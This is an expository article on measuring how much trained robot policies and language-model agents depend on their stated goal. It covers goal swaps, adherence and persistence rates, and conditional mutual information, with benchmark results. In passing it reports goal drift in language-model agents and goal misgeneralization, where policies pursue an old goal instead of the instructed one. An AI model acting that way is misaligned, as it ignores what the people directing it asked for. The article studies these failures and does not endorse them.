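# Measuring how much a trained policy's behavior depends on its stated goal

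## Stated goals, correlated cues and the question of dependence

A policy is a function that maps what a system observes to a probability for each available action. In current systems the function is usually a trained neural network. The observation may be a camera image or a page of text, and the action may be a movement of a robot arm or an order to buy shares. A network that can do many tasks needs an input that specifies the current one, so its designers add a description of the task, called the stated goal. This can be an instruction in words, a picture of the desired end state or a paragraph in a prompt. The resulting policy is called goal-conditioned and is written π(a|s,g), the probability of action a given the situation s and the stated goal g.

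A network can receive a goal g as input without its output depending on g. Training adjusts the network until its actions match the examples or earn the reward, and if something else in the situation already predicts the task, the network can do well with little or no use of g. A correlated cue is a feature of the situation that predicted the goal during training and can therefore stand in for it. For example, if every training example with a cabinet in view shows a person opening the cabinet, a kitchen robot may open the cabinet whatever the instruction.

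### Robot policies and language-model agents

Most recent measurements of goal dependence concern two kinds of system. One is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. Developers typically start from a network that already handles images and text and train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. Two VLAs that recur in the literature are OpenVLA-OFT, a version of the open-source OpenVLA model, and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

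VLAs are usually tested on LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated manipulation tasks, each with a written instruction and fifty human demonstrations. Each task has a goal predicate, a condition on the state of the simulated world that determines whether the robot has finished. Most evaluations use four suites of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, not how well they follow instructions. In their experiments, policies given an encoding of the full task description did no better than policies given an encoding of only the task number.

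Language-model agents are language models that act in steps through software tools. Their goal is stated in the system prompt, the text the model reads first. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put such agents in a simulated stock market and told them to maximize profits. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, reused the market, with either profit or low emissions as the goal, and added an emergency room in which the agent ranks waiting patients. These agents see no objects that could serve as cues to the goal, but they reread the record of their own earlier steps, which can point to a goal other than the one in the prompt.

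### Why success does not show that a policy uses its goal

A small example makes the problem exact. A robot arm faces a table with an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The table is green or white, and the stated goal names one fruit. In training, green goes with "apple" and white with "banana" 95% of the time. Consider four policies:

- The tracker takes the fruit that the goal names.
- The cue follower takes the apple on a green table and the banana on a white one, whatever the goal.
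- The mixed policy acts as the cue follower with probability 0.8 and as the tracker with probability 0.2.
- The contrary policy always takes the fruit that the goal does not name.

On new episodes with the same 95% pairing, they succeed at these rates:

| Policy | Color and goal agree (95% of episodes) | Color and goal conflict (5%) | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 100% | 100% | 100% |
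| Cue follower | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Mixed | 100% | 20% | 96% |
| Contrary | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Judged by success rate alone, the cue follower looks like a slightly clumsy tracker, since a gripper that sometimes slips could also explain its missing five points. A short test may not show even that gap. The cue follower has a 60% chance of succeeding in ten episodes out of ten (0.95 to the tenth power), and *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about ten trials per task on physical robots. The mixed policy is even harder to identify. It acts on the goal in one episode out of five and the cue follower never does, but their success rates differ by only one point. Telling them apart reliably by success rate would take several thousand episodes each, because only the 5% of episodes in which color and goal conflict provide evidence.

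The same reasoning applies to any set of tasks. Let P(g|s) be the probability, in the test set, that goal g accompanies situation s. A policy that never reads g can still carry out the most likely goal for each situation. If it makes no execution mistakes and each goal needs its own behavior, its success rate is the average over situations of the highest P(g|s). This gives 0.95 for the fruit table and 0.10 for a scene that ten goals share equally. The gap between this rate and 100% is the most that using the goal could add to the policy's score, and on many benchmarks it is very small.

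Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, measured it for LIBERO. They trained one VLA in the normal way and another with the instruction masked, so that the second could only ever learn from the images:

| LIBERO suite | With instruction | Trained without instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The way the suites are built explains the pattern. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), each Object task has its own set of distractors alongside its target, and the Spatial tasks differ only in the objects' starting positions. In both suites, the layout therefore identifies the task. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them.

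Chen and colleagues got much the same result with a far smaller policy. Without language, its success on the Goal suite fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, while no other suite lost more than 11.2 points. They explain that a policy that imitates demonstrations without seeing the goal learns the mixture p(a|s) = Σ_g p(a|s,g) P(g|s), which weights each goal's behavior by how often that goal occurs in the situation. When ten goals are equally likely, the policy in effect commits to one at random. On the fruit table, the same learner would reach for the apple in 95% of green episodes and the banana in 5%, and would succeed 90.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained a classifier alongside the policy to name the task from the first camera frame, which measures almost directly how well the scene predicts the goal. Without language, the classifier was right 8.6% of the time on the Goal suite, about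 chance. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark of fifty two-armed tasks, it was right more than 99.9% of the time, and removing the instruction slightly raised the policy's success, from 75.8% to 78.5%.

Scenes predict goals so well mostly because of how people collect the data. Lian and colleagues point out that a human operator typically performs one task over and over in a fixed scene. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, add that a demonstration supplies a pair of image and action for every frame but only one instruction, so the training data contain much more variety in images than in instructions. The link between scene and goal is weaker in some data than in others. When Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, the model without instructions reached a training error of 0.13, against 0.08 for the full model. They call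 the two comparable, but the first is about 60% higher, so the instructions in those recordings did carry information that the images lacked.

These experiments are limited because a policy trained without instructions is a different policy from one trained with them. Its high score shows that the test does not require the instruction, but leaves open whether the normally trained policy uses it. Removing the instruction only at test time comes closer to answering that question. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Vision Overrides Language* and found that OpenVLA-OFT kept an average success rate of 69.1% on LIBERO and π0.5 kept 51.7%. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the instructions with gibberish, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97 to 100% of episodes on the Object suite, so it does not need the real instructions for those tasks.

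A drop in success is harder to interpret. π0.5 fell to between 62 and 72% on the same suite when Xie and Alanwar made its instructions unreadable. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) measured 31.6% for it with an empty prompt, against 91.0% normally. π0.5 may rely on the instruction even where the scene would suffice, or an empty or garbled instruction may disrupt the network because it is unlike anything in training. The gap between 31.6% and 62% for nominally the same model suggests that details of the setup matter a good deal, and neither figure should count as a measurement of goal use.

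Policies with similarly high scores can also differ widely in how they handle language. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six released robot policies on LIBERO, and all six averaged between 96.5% and 98.1%. When the team reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the scores spanned 31 points.

A policy's dependence on its instruction matters because a person can change the instruction. If someone at the green table asks for the banana, the cue follower delivers the apple every time, and its 95% success rate doesn't reveal this. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy competently pursues the wrong goal once conditions change. Chen and colleagues treat language as a tool for resolving ambiguity that is unnecessary when the scene settles the task, which is reasonable for a robot that will only ever meet its training pairings.

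### Sensitivity, adherence and encoding

The claim that a policy "uses" its goal can mean at least three things, and it pays to keep them apart.

*Sensitivity* means that the action changes when the goal changes but the situation stays the same. In symbols, π(a|s,g) differs from π(a|s,g′) for some action a.

*Adherence* means that the action changes toward the new goal: given g′ in place of g, the policy pursues g′.

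*Encoding* means that an observer can read the goal from the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute between input and output.

The contrary policy shows that sensitivity does not imply adherence. It always reaches for the banana when the goal is "apple" and for the apple when the goal is "banana", so it never carries out the goal. Yet its action depends on the goal as completely as the tracker's does, and anyone who knew its rule could infer the goal from its movements without error. A statistic that measures only *how much* the action varies with the goal must therefore be the same for both policies. The cue follower has neither sensitivity nor adherence, and the mixed policy has both in one episode out of five.

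A policy's behavior can depend on its instruction without following the goal the instruction states. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, replaced π0.5's instructions with random sentences on the LIBERO Object suite, and success fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Yet when the instruction was a sensible one that named a different object in view, the policy still headed for the old target in 86.5% of trials. Changing the words could disrupt the behavior but seldom redirected it. The paraphrase results of Wang and colleagues show another sensitivity that has little to do with the goal. A reworded instruction states the same goal, so a policy that fails on it is responding to the wording.

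Adherence implies sensitivity if the two goals call for different actions, but one matching outcome is not enough to establish adherence. The cue follower takes the apple on a green table when the goal says "apple", but only by coincidence. Xie and Alanwar observed the same effect in OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal suite. Given an unreadable instruction, it still completed the intended task in 10 to 13% of episodes, because it carried out one default task each time and that task was sometimes the intended one.

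Of the three claims, encoding implies the least about behavior. The tracker, the mixed policy and the contrary policy must all encode the goal, since their actions vary with it. The cue follower's behavior doesn't show whether it encodes the goal. One cue follower might discard the goal at its first layer while another carries it intact to the last layer and gives it no weight, and the two would act identically. Some real policies resemble the second kind. Grant and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the late layers of several VLAs and could identify the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy, although the robots' behavior hardly varied with the prompt. Jiang and colleagues could recover the newly named object almost perfectly from inside policies that were reaching for the old one. Language-model agents show something similar in their own text. When Menon and colleagues had agents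 switch goals partway through a run, most of the agents correctly identified the new goal, but several then failed to adjust their investments to match it.

Each of the main measures bears on one or two of these claims. A goal swap, which changes only the stated goal, tests sensitivity, and also tests adherence if the experimenter records which goal the policy then pursues. Conditional mutual information, the number of bits the action reveals about the goal once the situation is known, concerns only sensitivity. Attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share in the output, also concerns only sensitivity. A probe, the kind of classifier that Grant and colleagues trained, tests encoding. Scoring behavior against rival goals bears on adherence because it identifies which goal best accounts for what the policy did.

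## Swapping the goal while the situation stays fixed

The four policies at the fruit table differ most in the 5% of episodes in which the table color and the stated goal conflict. An evaluator can create such conflicts deliberately by swapping the goal in situations from the policy's training.

### The protocol

A goal swap takes four steps:

1. Fix an initial state. The objects, their positions and the robot's pose are the same in every run.
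2. Choose a new goal g′ that is achievable from that state and calls for different behavior from the original goal g.
3. Run the policy from that state under g, reset everything, and run it again under g′.
4. Score the run under g′ twice, once against g′ and once against g.

The adherence rate is the share of swap trials in which the policy pursues the newly stated goal, and the persistence rate is the share in which it pursues the goal that went with the situation in training. Over N trials,

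A = (1/N) Σ 1[policy pursues g′] and P = (1/N) Σ 1[policy pursues g],

where 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If a trial can count toward only one goal, the remainder 1 − A − P covers trials in which the policy stalls or does something else entirely. The second score matters because a robot that flails and a robot that smoothly carries out the old task both have an adherence rate of zero.

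At the fruit table, the swap asks for the banana on a green table and for the apple on a white one:

| Policy | Takes the named fruit under the original goal | Adherence | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cue follower | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Contrary | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tracker and the cue follower differ by only five points in overall success but are at opposite ends of the scale in swap trials. Twenty swap trials, rather than thousands of ordinary episodes, are usually enough to tell the mixed policy from the cue follower. The mixed policy has a 99% chance of taking the newly named fruit at least once in twenty trials (1 − 0.8²⁰), and the cue follower never takes it.

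The cue follower and the contrary policy have identical swap scores, and only the run under the original goal tells them apart. An experimenter who skips that run can mistake a policy that always does the opposite of its goal for one that ignores the goal.

An adherence rate also needs a baseline. A policy that grabs an object at random has an adherence rate of 50% when choosing between the two fruits and about 17% when choosing among six objects.

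Ensuring that the new goal is achievable is harder than it sounds. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of eight simulated tasks with six to twelve instructions for each initial state. The benchmark keeps an initial state only if a programmed expert could carry out every one of its instructions, which left 566 of 1,006 candidates. The expert may have failed on some of the other 440 even though their instructions were achievable. Still, an experimenter who assumes that every sensible-sounding instruction is achievable will probably count some failures on impossible instructions as failures to follow the goal.

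### A precedent in animal learning

Psychologists developed a test of the same form decades ago. A rat trained to press a lever for food may press it to get the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets and then paired eating the pellets with illness. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, makes the food less desirable without changing the lever. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a review of research on maze learning in rats, gives the usual interpretation: if an animal keeps responding, it is acting from habit, and if it stops, it was acting for the outcome. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less, but in later experiments, rats with much longer practice tended to keep pressing.

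Continued pressing corresponds to persistence in a goal swap, but the manipulations differ. Devaluation changes the worth of an outcome, which the rat learns by eating the pellets and falling ill, so it tests whether behavior depends on a learned value. A goal swap changes only an explicit instruction, so it tests whether behavior depends on a description that someone supplies. Devaluation with a single lever also has no counterpart to the adherence rate, because it can show that the rat gives up the old response but offers the rat no new target.

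### Five ways to change an instruction

Experimenters change robots' instructions in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. The table uses a scene with a ketchup bottle and a milk carton, where the original instruction is to get the ketchup.

| Change | Goal now stated | What a tracker would do | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name another object in the scene ("milk") | A different, achievable goal | Fetch the milk | Adherence and persistence |
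| Name an absent object ("umbrella") | A goal that nobody could achieve | Undefined | Whether the policy acts regardless |
| Substitute an unrelated sentence | Usually none | Undefined | Whether unfamiliar words disturb the behavior |
| Leave the instruction empty | None | Undefined | What the policy does by default |
| Paraphrase the instruction | The same goal | Fetch the ketchup | Whether the wording affects the behavior |

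Only the first change tests adherence, because it is the only one for which the scene contains a different right answer. A paraphrase tests whether behavior stays the same when the goal does, and the cue follower passes that test perfectly. Even a perfect score on LIBERO-Para, which Guo and colleagues cite as a benchmark of robustness to paraphrases, therefore cannot establish that a policy uses its goal.

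A policy's response to a request for an absent object is hard to interpret because fetching the ketchup may be as good a response as any. Jiang and colleagues used a version of this test in which a program replaced the object words in an instruction with random nouns such as "cat" or "volcano". On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes with random nouns, against 98.2% with the original instructions. But the program found the words to replace by matching them against a list of 45 common object names, which contains "basket", "butter" and "sauce" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing". In five of the suite's ten tasks, it therefore seems to have replaced only "basket" and left the target's name in the instruction.

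Removing the instruction shows what a policy does by default. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, success rates in this condition differed between suites, which the reported averages don't show. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate stayed between 83% and 98% on Spatial, Object and Long, and π0.5's stayed between 57% and 72%. On the Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes the ten tasks, their rates fell to 10.0% and 10.2%, similar to those of policies trained without instructions.

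*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle that a model ignores an instruction if it can predict the right action without it. In the Goal suite, the policy needs the instruction. Running the suite with its normal instructions is in effect a goal swap that the policies have practiced, and OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each complete about 98% of the episodes. These networks can clearly select behavior by instruction, but it is an open question whether they still do in scenes where training supplied a single goal.

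### The newly named target and the old one

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang and colleagues) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that tests policies trained on the ordinary LIBERO tasks by giving them new instructions in LIBERO's existing scene layouts. It has fifty tasks. Fifteen (CF-Spatial) target objects that were only background in training, ten (CF-Object) target a different object from the trained one, and ten (CF-Long) require longer sequences with new targets. The other fifteen (CF-OOD, for "out of distribution") involve objects that the policy did not see in LIBERO training. Each policy attempts each task fifty times.

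Fang and colleagues measured a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, and a success rate, the share in which it also completes the task. They computed both rates for the new instruction, to measure adherence, and for the original training task, to measure persistence. The table shows averages over the four suites. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5, and X-VLA is a smaller model from another group.

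| Policy | Touches new target | Touches old target | Completes new task | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies touched the old target more often than the new one, and they completed the old task about three times as often as the new one or more. For OpenVLA-OFT, the new instruction made hardly any difference to where the arm went. The two grounding rates can sum to more than 100% because a trial counts toward both if the gripper touches both objects. On CF-Long, for example, π0.5 touched the new target in 51.6% of trials and the old one in 58.4%.

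Results also vary widely between suites, which the averages don't show. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the new target in 70.9% of trials and the old one in 37.1%. X-VLA completed the new task in 47.6% of CF-Long trials and the old one in 9.1%, and that suite accounts for most of its average success. On CF-Object, no policy touched the new target in more than 11.4% of trials. An adherence rate therefore describes a policy on a particular set of scenes and goals, and a single figure should not be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

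π0 is also a good illustration of why an empty instruction is a poor substitute for a swap. Without instructions its average success on the ordinary LIBERO suites fell from 94.2% to 18.5%, while π0.5 only fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. By that measure, π0 depends on language far more. Yet on LIBERO-CF the two touched the newly named target about equally often. π0 needed *some* instruction in order to function, but when the instruction named a new object it was no more likely to go there.

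Jiang and colleagues ran a narrower and cleaner swap. They used LIBERO's Object suite, where every instruction has the form "pick up the X and place it in the basket", and replaced X with each of the other five objects in the scene, leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Each object also appeared in the training data. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. They also ran the two VLAs on physical robots in six scenes. They counted a trial toward a target if the policy committed to approaching or manipulating that target, and separately recorded whether the policy finished the task.

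| Setting and policy | Approaches new target | Completes new task | Approaches old target | Completes old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation: GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation: FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation: LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Physical robot: π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
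| Physical robot: GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

In simulation, the policies approached the old target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. A policy that grabbed one of the six objects at random would have approached the new target in about 17% of trials, and every policy here did so less often. The physical robots behaved much the same way, so the pattern is not a quirk of the simulator. Fang and colleagues also got similar results for π0.5 on CF-Object, which is nearly the same test. The policy touched the new target in 11.4% of trials and completed the old task in 66.8%, close to the 13.0% and 69.5% in the table. In about 8% of the physical trials, π0.5 approached neither object, which rarely happened in simulation.

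The behavior of these four networks does depend on their instructions. Jiang and colleagues also corrupted the instructions and measured success at the *original* task. The next table compares those results, all from the Object suite, with the valid swaps.

| Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Random nouns | 96.6% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 83.4% |
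| Names another object in the scene | 69.5% | 90.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| Random sentence | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |

Changing the instruction disrupts π0.5 more than it redirects it, and this gap is wider in GR00T and LingBot-VA. A random sentence cut GR00T's success almost in half, but when the instruction named a different object, GR00T completed the old task 90.9% of the time and the new one 0.5% of the time.

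The most likely reason is that "Pick up the milk and place it in the basket" resembles the sentences in the training data, whereas a remark about a hollow lamp resting next to a volcano does not. The corruption results also don't predict adherence. FastWAM lost the least performance when given random sentences but had the lowest adherence rate. π0.5 lost the second least and had the highest adherence rate, while the two policies that lost the most adhered in fewer than 2% of trials.

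On the Goal suite, where the scene does not determine the task, the same corruptions reduced success more. With random sentences, every policy's success rate was between 4% and 12%. With random nouns, π0.5 succeeded 81.5% of the time and FastWAM 49.0%, presumably because the remaining verbs and prepositions ("open", "on top of") are enough to identify some of the ten tasks.

In the two-armed RoboTwin tasks, the first camera frame already identifies the task, yet replacing the instruction with random sentences cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9% and FastWAM's from 91.9% to 51.0%. Like the drops under unreadable instructions on LIBERO, these drops don't measure how much a policy uses its goal.

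### Lack of skill or disregard of the goal

There is a serious objection to reading low adherence as disregard of the goal. It rests on three premises:

1. A swap asks for a goal that rarely or never accompanied this scene in training. Had it done so often, the scene would not have predicted the old goal and there would be no cue to test.
2. What a network can do may depend on the scene. A policy that has practiced lifting the milk in one layout may be unable to lift it in another.
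3. A policy that cannot carry out a goal will fail at it, however much weight it gives to the instruction.

A low adherence rate may therefore reflect a lack of skill, and the policy might have followed the stated goal if it had been able to.

The first premise is true almost by construction. The third holds for completing a task but much less for approaching or touching an object, since a robot that is bad at lifting milk cartons can still move toward one. Grounding is therefore worth reporting separately from success. In one trial with a physical robot arm, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on twenty demonstrations of picking up a roll of tape and one demonstration each for a mustard bottle and a can of Pringles. Asked ten times for the Pringles, the robot went for the can eight times and lifted it twice. The 80% grounding rate suggests that the robot usually went for the right object but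 failed to lift it, whereas the 20% success rate alone would make it look as if the robot ignored the instruction.

The dispute is therefore mostly about the second premise, and the most useful evidence comes from a control in simulation. Fang and colleagues removed the training task's object from the CF-Spatial scenes but kept the same instructions and the objects named in them.

| Policy | Touches new target, full scene | Touches new target, old object removed | Completes new task, full scene | Completes new task, old object removed |
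|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% | 31.9% | 1.1% | 14.4% |
| π0 | 70.9% | 92.7% | 34.4% | 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% | 68.5% | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the old object, which the new tasks do not involve, doubled average success, so the policies had not failed only because they could not perform the new tasks. π0.5 completed 24.4% of the new tasks with the old object in view and 54.4% with it removed, which suggests it had the necessary skill in at least about 54% of cases. The old object's presence therefore accounted for about 30 of the 76 points by which π0.5 fell short of 100% in the full scene.

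Even in the reduced scenes, the policies failed to complete 60% of the new tasks and failed to touch the target in more than a third of the trials, though lack of skill could explain much of this. Removing an object also changes the situation, which was supposed to stay fixed. A policy that ignores its instruction and takes whatever graspable object is left once the object it usually takes is gone would improve in the same way. Swapping the goal between two of the remaining objects would distinguish that policy from one that follows the instruction when nothing distracts it. The control also covers only one of the four suites, the one where adherence was already highest for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT.

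Jiang and colleagues' simulated trials are also relevant to the second premise. π0.5 approached the new target in 13.0% of cases and completed the task in 11.5%, so nearly nine in ten of its approaches succeeded, compared with eight in ten for the old target. This suggests that π0.5 was as capable as ever when it approached the new target, though those trials may have been unusually easy. The other three policies approached the new target too rarely for a meaningful comparison.

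A scene with three identical white cups holds the object constant and varies only its position. Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one each for the left and right cups, a ratio close to the 95% pairing at the fruit table. Each instruction then got ten trials:

| Instruction | Went for the middle cup | Went for the left cup | Went for the right cup |
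|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 8 (8 lifted) | 2 (1 lifted) | 0 |
| "Right" | 7 (7 lifted) | 0 | 3 (3 lifted) |

The robot lifted the wrong cup every time it tried, and it lifted the correct cup in four of the five trials in which it went for it. The samples are very small, and one could still argue that the robot had not learned to reach left, since that is a somewhat different movement from reaching to the middle. But a policy that cannot reach a cup to the left would be expected to reach and miss at least some of the time, and this one usually went straight to the middle.

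The hardest case for the objection is an instruction that asks for less than the trained task. In another scene, π0.5 had learned to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When told to put only the apple on the tray, it often added the banana as well. The requested task was the first half of one the robot had practiced twenty times, so it required no new grasp or movement. The objection perhaps holds here only if stopping after the apple, which the robot had hardly practiced, counts as a skill.

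Another approach is to train the policy on every instruction it will face, which makes the first premise false. RoboInF allows this because its training demonstrations cover all of the instructions for each initial state. After that training, π0.5 sorted blocks in the requested order in 97.2% of trials. There were six possible orders, so a policy that ignored the instruction could have averaged at most about 17%. Guo and colleagues also checked *how* the robot did each task. On average, π0.5 reached the required final state in 79.3% of trials but met every requirement of the instruction in only 52.4%. The gap was widest for shaking a bottle in a specified way, where π0.5 reached the final state in 99.0% of trials and met every requirement in 1.9%.

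Lack of skill probably explains the failures on the bottle task. No system tested met the shaking instructions in more than 1.9% of trials, including OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, which chose targets and movements for a fixed motion program. When every system fails, it is more likely that the requirement is hard or the check is strict than that they all overlooked the instruction. The cause is harder to identify in other tasks. When every instruction is equally familiar, the policy has no old goal to persist in, and a failed trial may be a poor attempt at the right procedure or a successful execution of the wrong one. Telling them apart requires scoring each run against all the instructions that were possible from that initial state, as the breakdown of the three cups does for position.

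## Mutual information between goal and action

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much a policy's action reveals about the goal it received. It covers all the goals at once and, unlike an adherence rate, does not require an experimenter to decide what counts as pursuing each one.

### Entropy and conditional mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity is. If X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is

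H(X) = −Σ_x P(x) log₂ P(x).

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. At the green fruit table, where the goal is "apple" 95% of the time and "banana" 5% of the time, the goal has an entropy of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits. Hearing "banana" there gives 4.32 bits of information, but this happens rarely.

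Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who knows Y. The conditional mutual information between action and goal is a difference between two such quantities:

I(A;G|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,G).

Given the situation S, the mutual information between the goal G and the action A is H(A|S) − H(A|G,S). The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the action when they see only the situation, and the second is their uncertainty when they also know the goal. If the policy ignores its goal, knowing the goal doesn't help predict the action, so the difference is zero. Otherwise it is positive. The difference also equals H(G|S) − H(G|A,S), which is how much seeing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the goal.

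A more practical form uses the goal-averaged policy, a mixture of the kind that an imitator learns when it can't see the goal:

π(a|s) = Σ_g P(g|s) π(a|s,g).

The two entropies are then

H(A|S) = −Σ_s P(s) Σ_g P(g|s) Σ_a π(a|s,g) log₂ π(a|s),

H(A|S,G) = −Σ_s P(s) Σ_g P(g|s) Σ_a π(a|s,g) log₂ π(a|s,g).

The first line replaces the π(a|s) outside the logarithm with its definition, so both lines now have the same weights. Subtracting the second from the first gives

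I(A;G|S) = Σ_s P(s) Σ_g P(g|s) Σ_a π(a|s,g) log₂ [π(a|s,g) / π(a|s)].

The innermost sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only when the two are identical. Conditional mutual information is therefore the average divergence between the policy's action distribution given its goal and its action distribution averaged over goals.

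At the green table, the mixed policy always takes the apple when the goal is "apple" and takes it with probability 0.8 when the goal is "banana". Averaged over the training goals, it takes the apple 99% of the time. The divergence from this average is 0.014 bits for "apple" and 0.619 bits for "banana". Weighting these by the goals' training frequencies, 95% and 5%, gives a mutual information of 0.045 bits.

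### Computing and estimating it

When the actions form a short list, the calculation is exact. The experimenter runs the network once per goal on the same situation, reads off the action probabilities, averages them and computes the divergences from that average. The robot or agent has to act only to supply realistic situations.

With continuous actions, such as joint movements, the sum over actions becomes an integral. If the network outputs a probability density with a known formula, the experimenter can estimate the mutual information by repeatedly sampling a goal and then an action for that goal, and averaging log₂ [π(a|s,g) / π(a|s)] over the samples.

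Many robot policies provide no convenient density. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained, for example, produces a movement by gradually refining random noise, which yields samples but not their probabilities. A classifier can fill the gap. Cundy and Ermon (2020), in *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients*, wanted to know how much a system's actions disclose about a sensitive fact, such as an employee's medical condition. They trained a model to predict the fact from the action and computed the information from its predictions. For goals, the equivalent is a classifier q(g|s,a) that guesses the goal from the situation and the action, and the estimate is

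H(G|S) + average of log₂ q(g|s,a).

If the experimenter knows how often each goal occurs in each situation, this estimate is a lower bound on I(A;G|S), because on average no classifier can score better than the true probabilities. A weak classifier therefore makes a policy look less sensitive to its goal than it is. The experimenter also has to score the classifier on fresh data, since one that has memorized its training examples will overstate the information.

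With continuous actions, the score can also be high when the goal barely affects behavior. Suppose a robot always fetches the ketchup, but raises its arm a tenth of a millimeter higher when told to fetch milk. If its movements contain no random noise, they reveal the goal completely, and the policy gets the highest possible score. Defining the action more coarsely, for example as the object the gripper approaches, avoids this.

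### Origins in goal-directed reinforcement learning

The measure began as a way to find how little an agent needs to know about its goal. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, started from the idea that organisms limit how much information they process because processing uses energy. They defined relevant goal information as the smallest I(A;G|S) with which an agent can achieve a given level of reward. To find it, they searched for the policy that minimizes I(A;G|S) − β × (expected reward), where β sets the weight of reward relative to information.

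In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), van Dijk and Polani used the quantity to find useful subgoals, which they took to be states where the agent has to take new information about its goal into account. Later researchers usually credit the 2011 paper with the idea, but the 2010 paper had already defined the quantity.

Two groups then built this quantity into the training of neural networks, for different reasons. In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) trained an agent, Alice, who knows the goal of a game, while a second agent, Bob, must infer it by watching her. They added β × I(A;G|S) to Alice's reward. She learned to reveal her goal when β was positive, and Bob earned more, but she learned to hide it when β was negative, and Bob earned less.

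Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, used only the penalty. They wanted agents to follow a default behavior that works for many goals and depart from it only at what they call decision states, such as the junction of a T-shaped maze. An agent trained this way on two-room mazes solved nearly all mazes of ten small rooms, while an ordinary goal-conditioned agent solved fewer than half. The method penalizes the information that a compressed internal code contains about the goal. This is an upper bound on the mutual information between goal and action, because the goal affects the action only through the code.

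None of these researchers set out to test whether a trained policy uses its goal. High mutual information between goal and action isn't good in itself, since Goyal and colleagues improved performance in new mazes by reducing it.

### The fruit table in bits

The table gives I(A;G|S) for the four policies, first with goals at their training frequencies and then with "apple" and "banana" equally likely at each table.

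| Policy | Training frequencies | Both goals equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 0.286 bits | 1 bit |
| Mixed | 0.045 bits | 0.108 bits |
| Cue follower | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Contrary | 0.286 bits | 1 bit |

The contrary policy scores as high as the tracker in both columns although it never obeys, so the measure captures sensitivity and not adherence.

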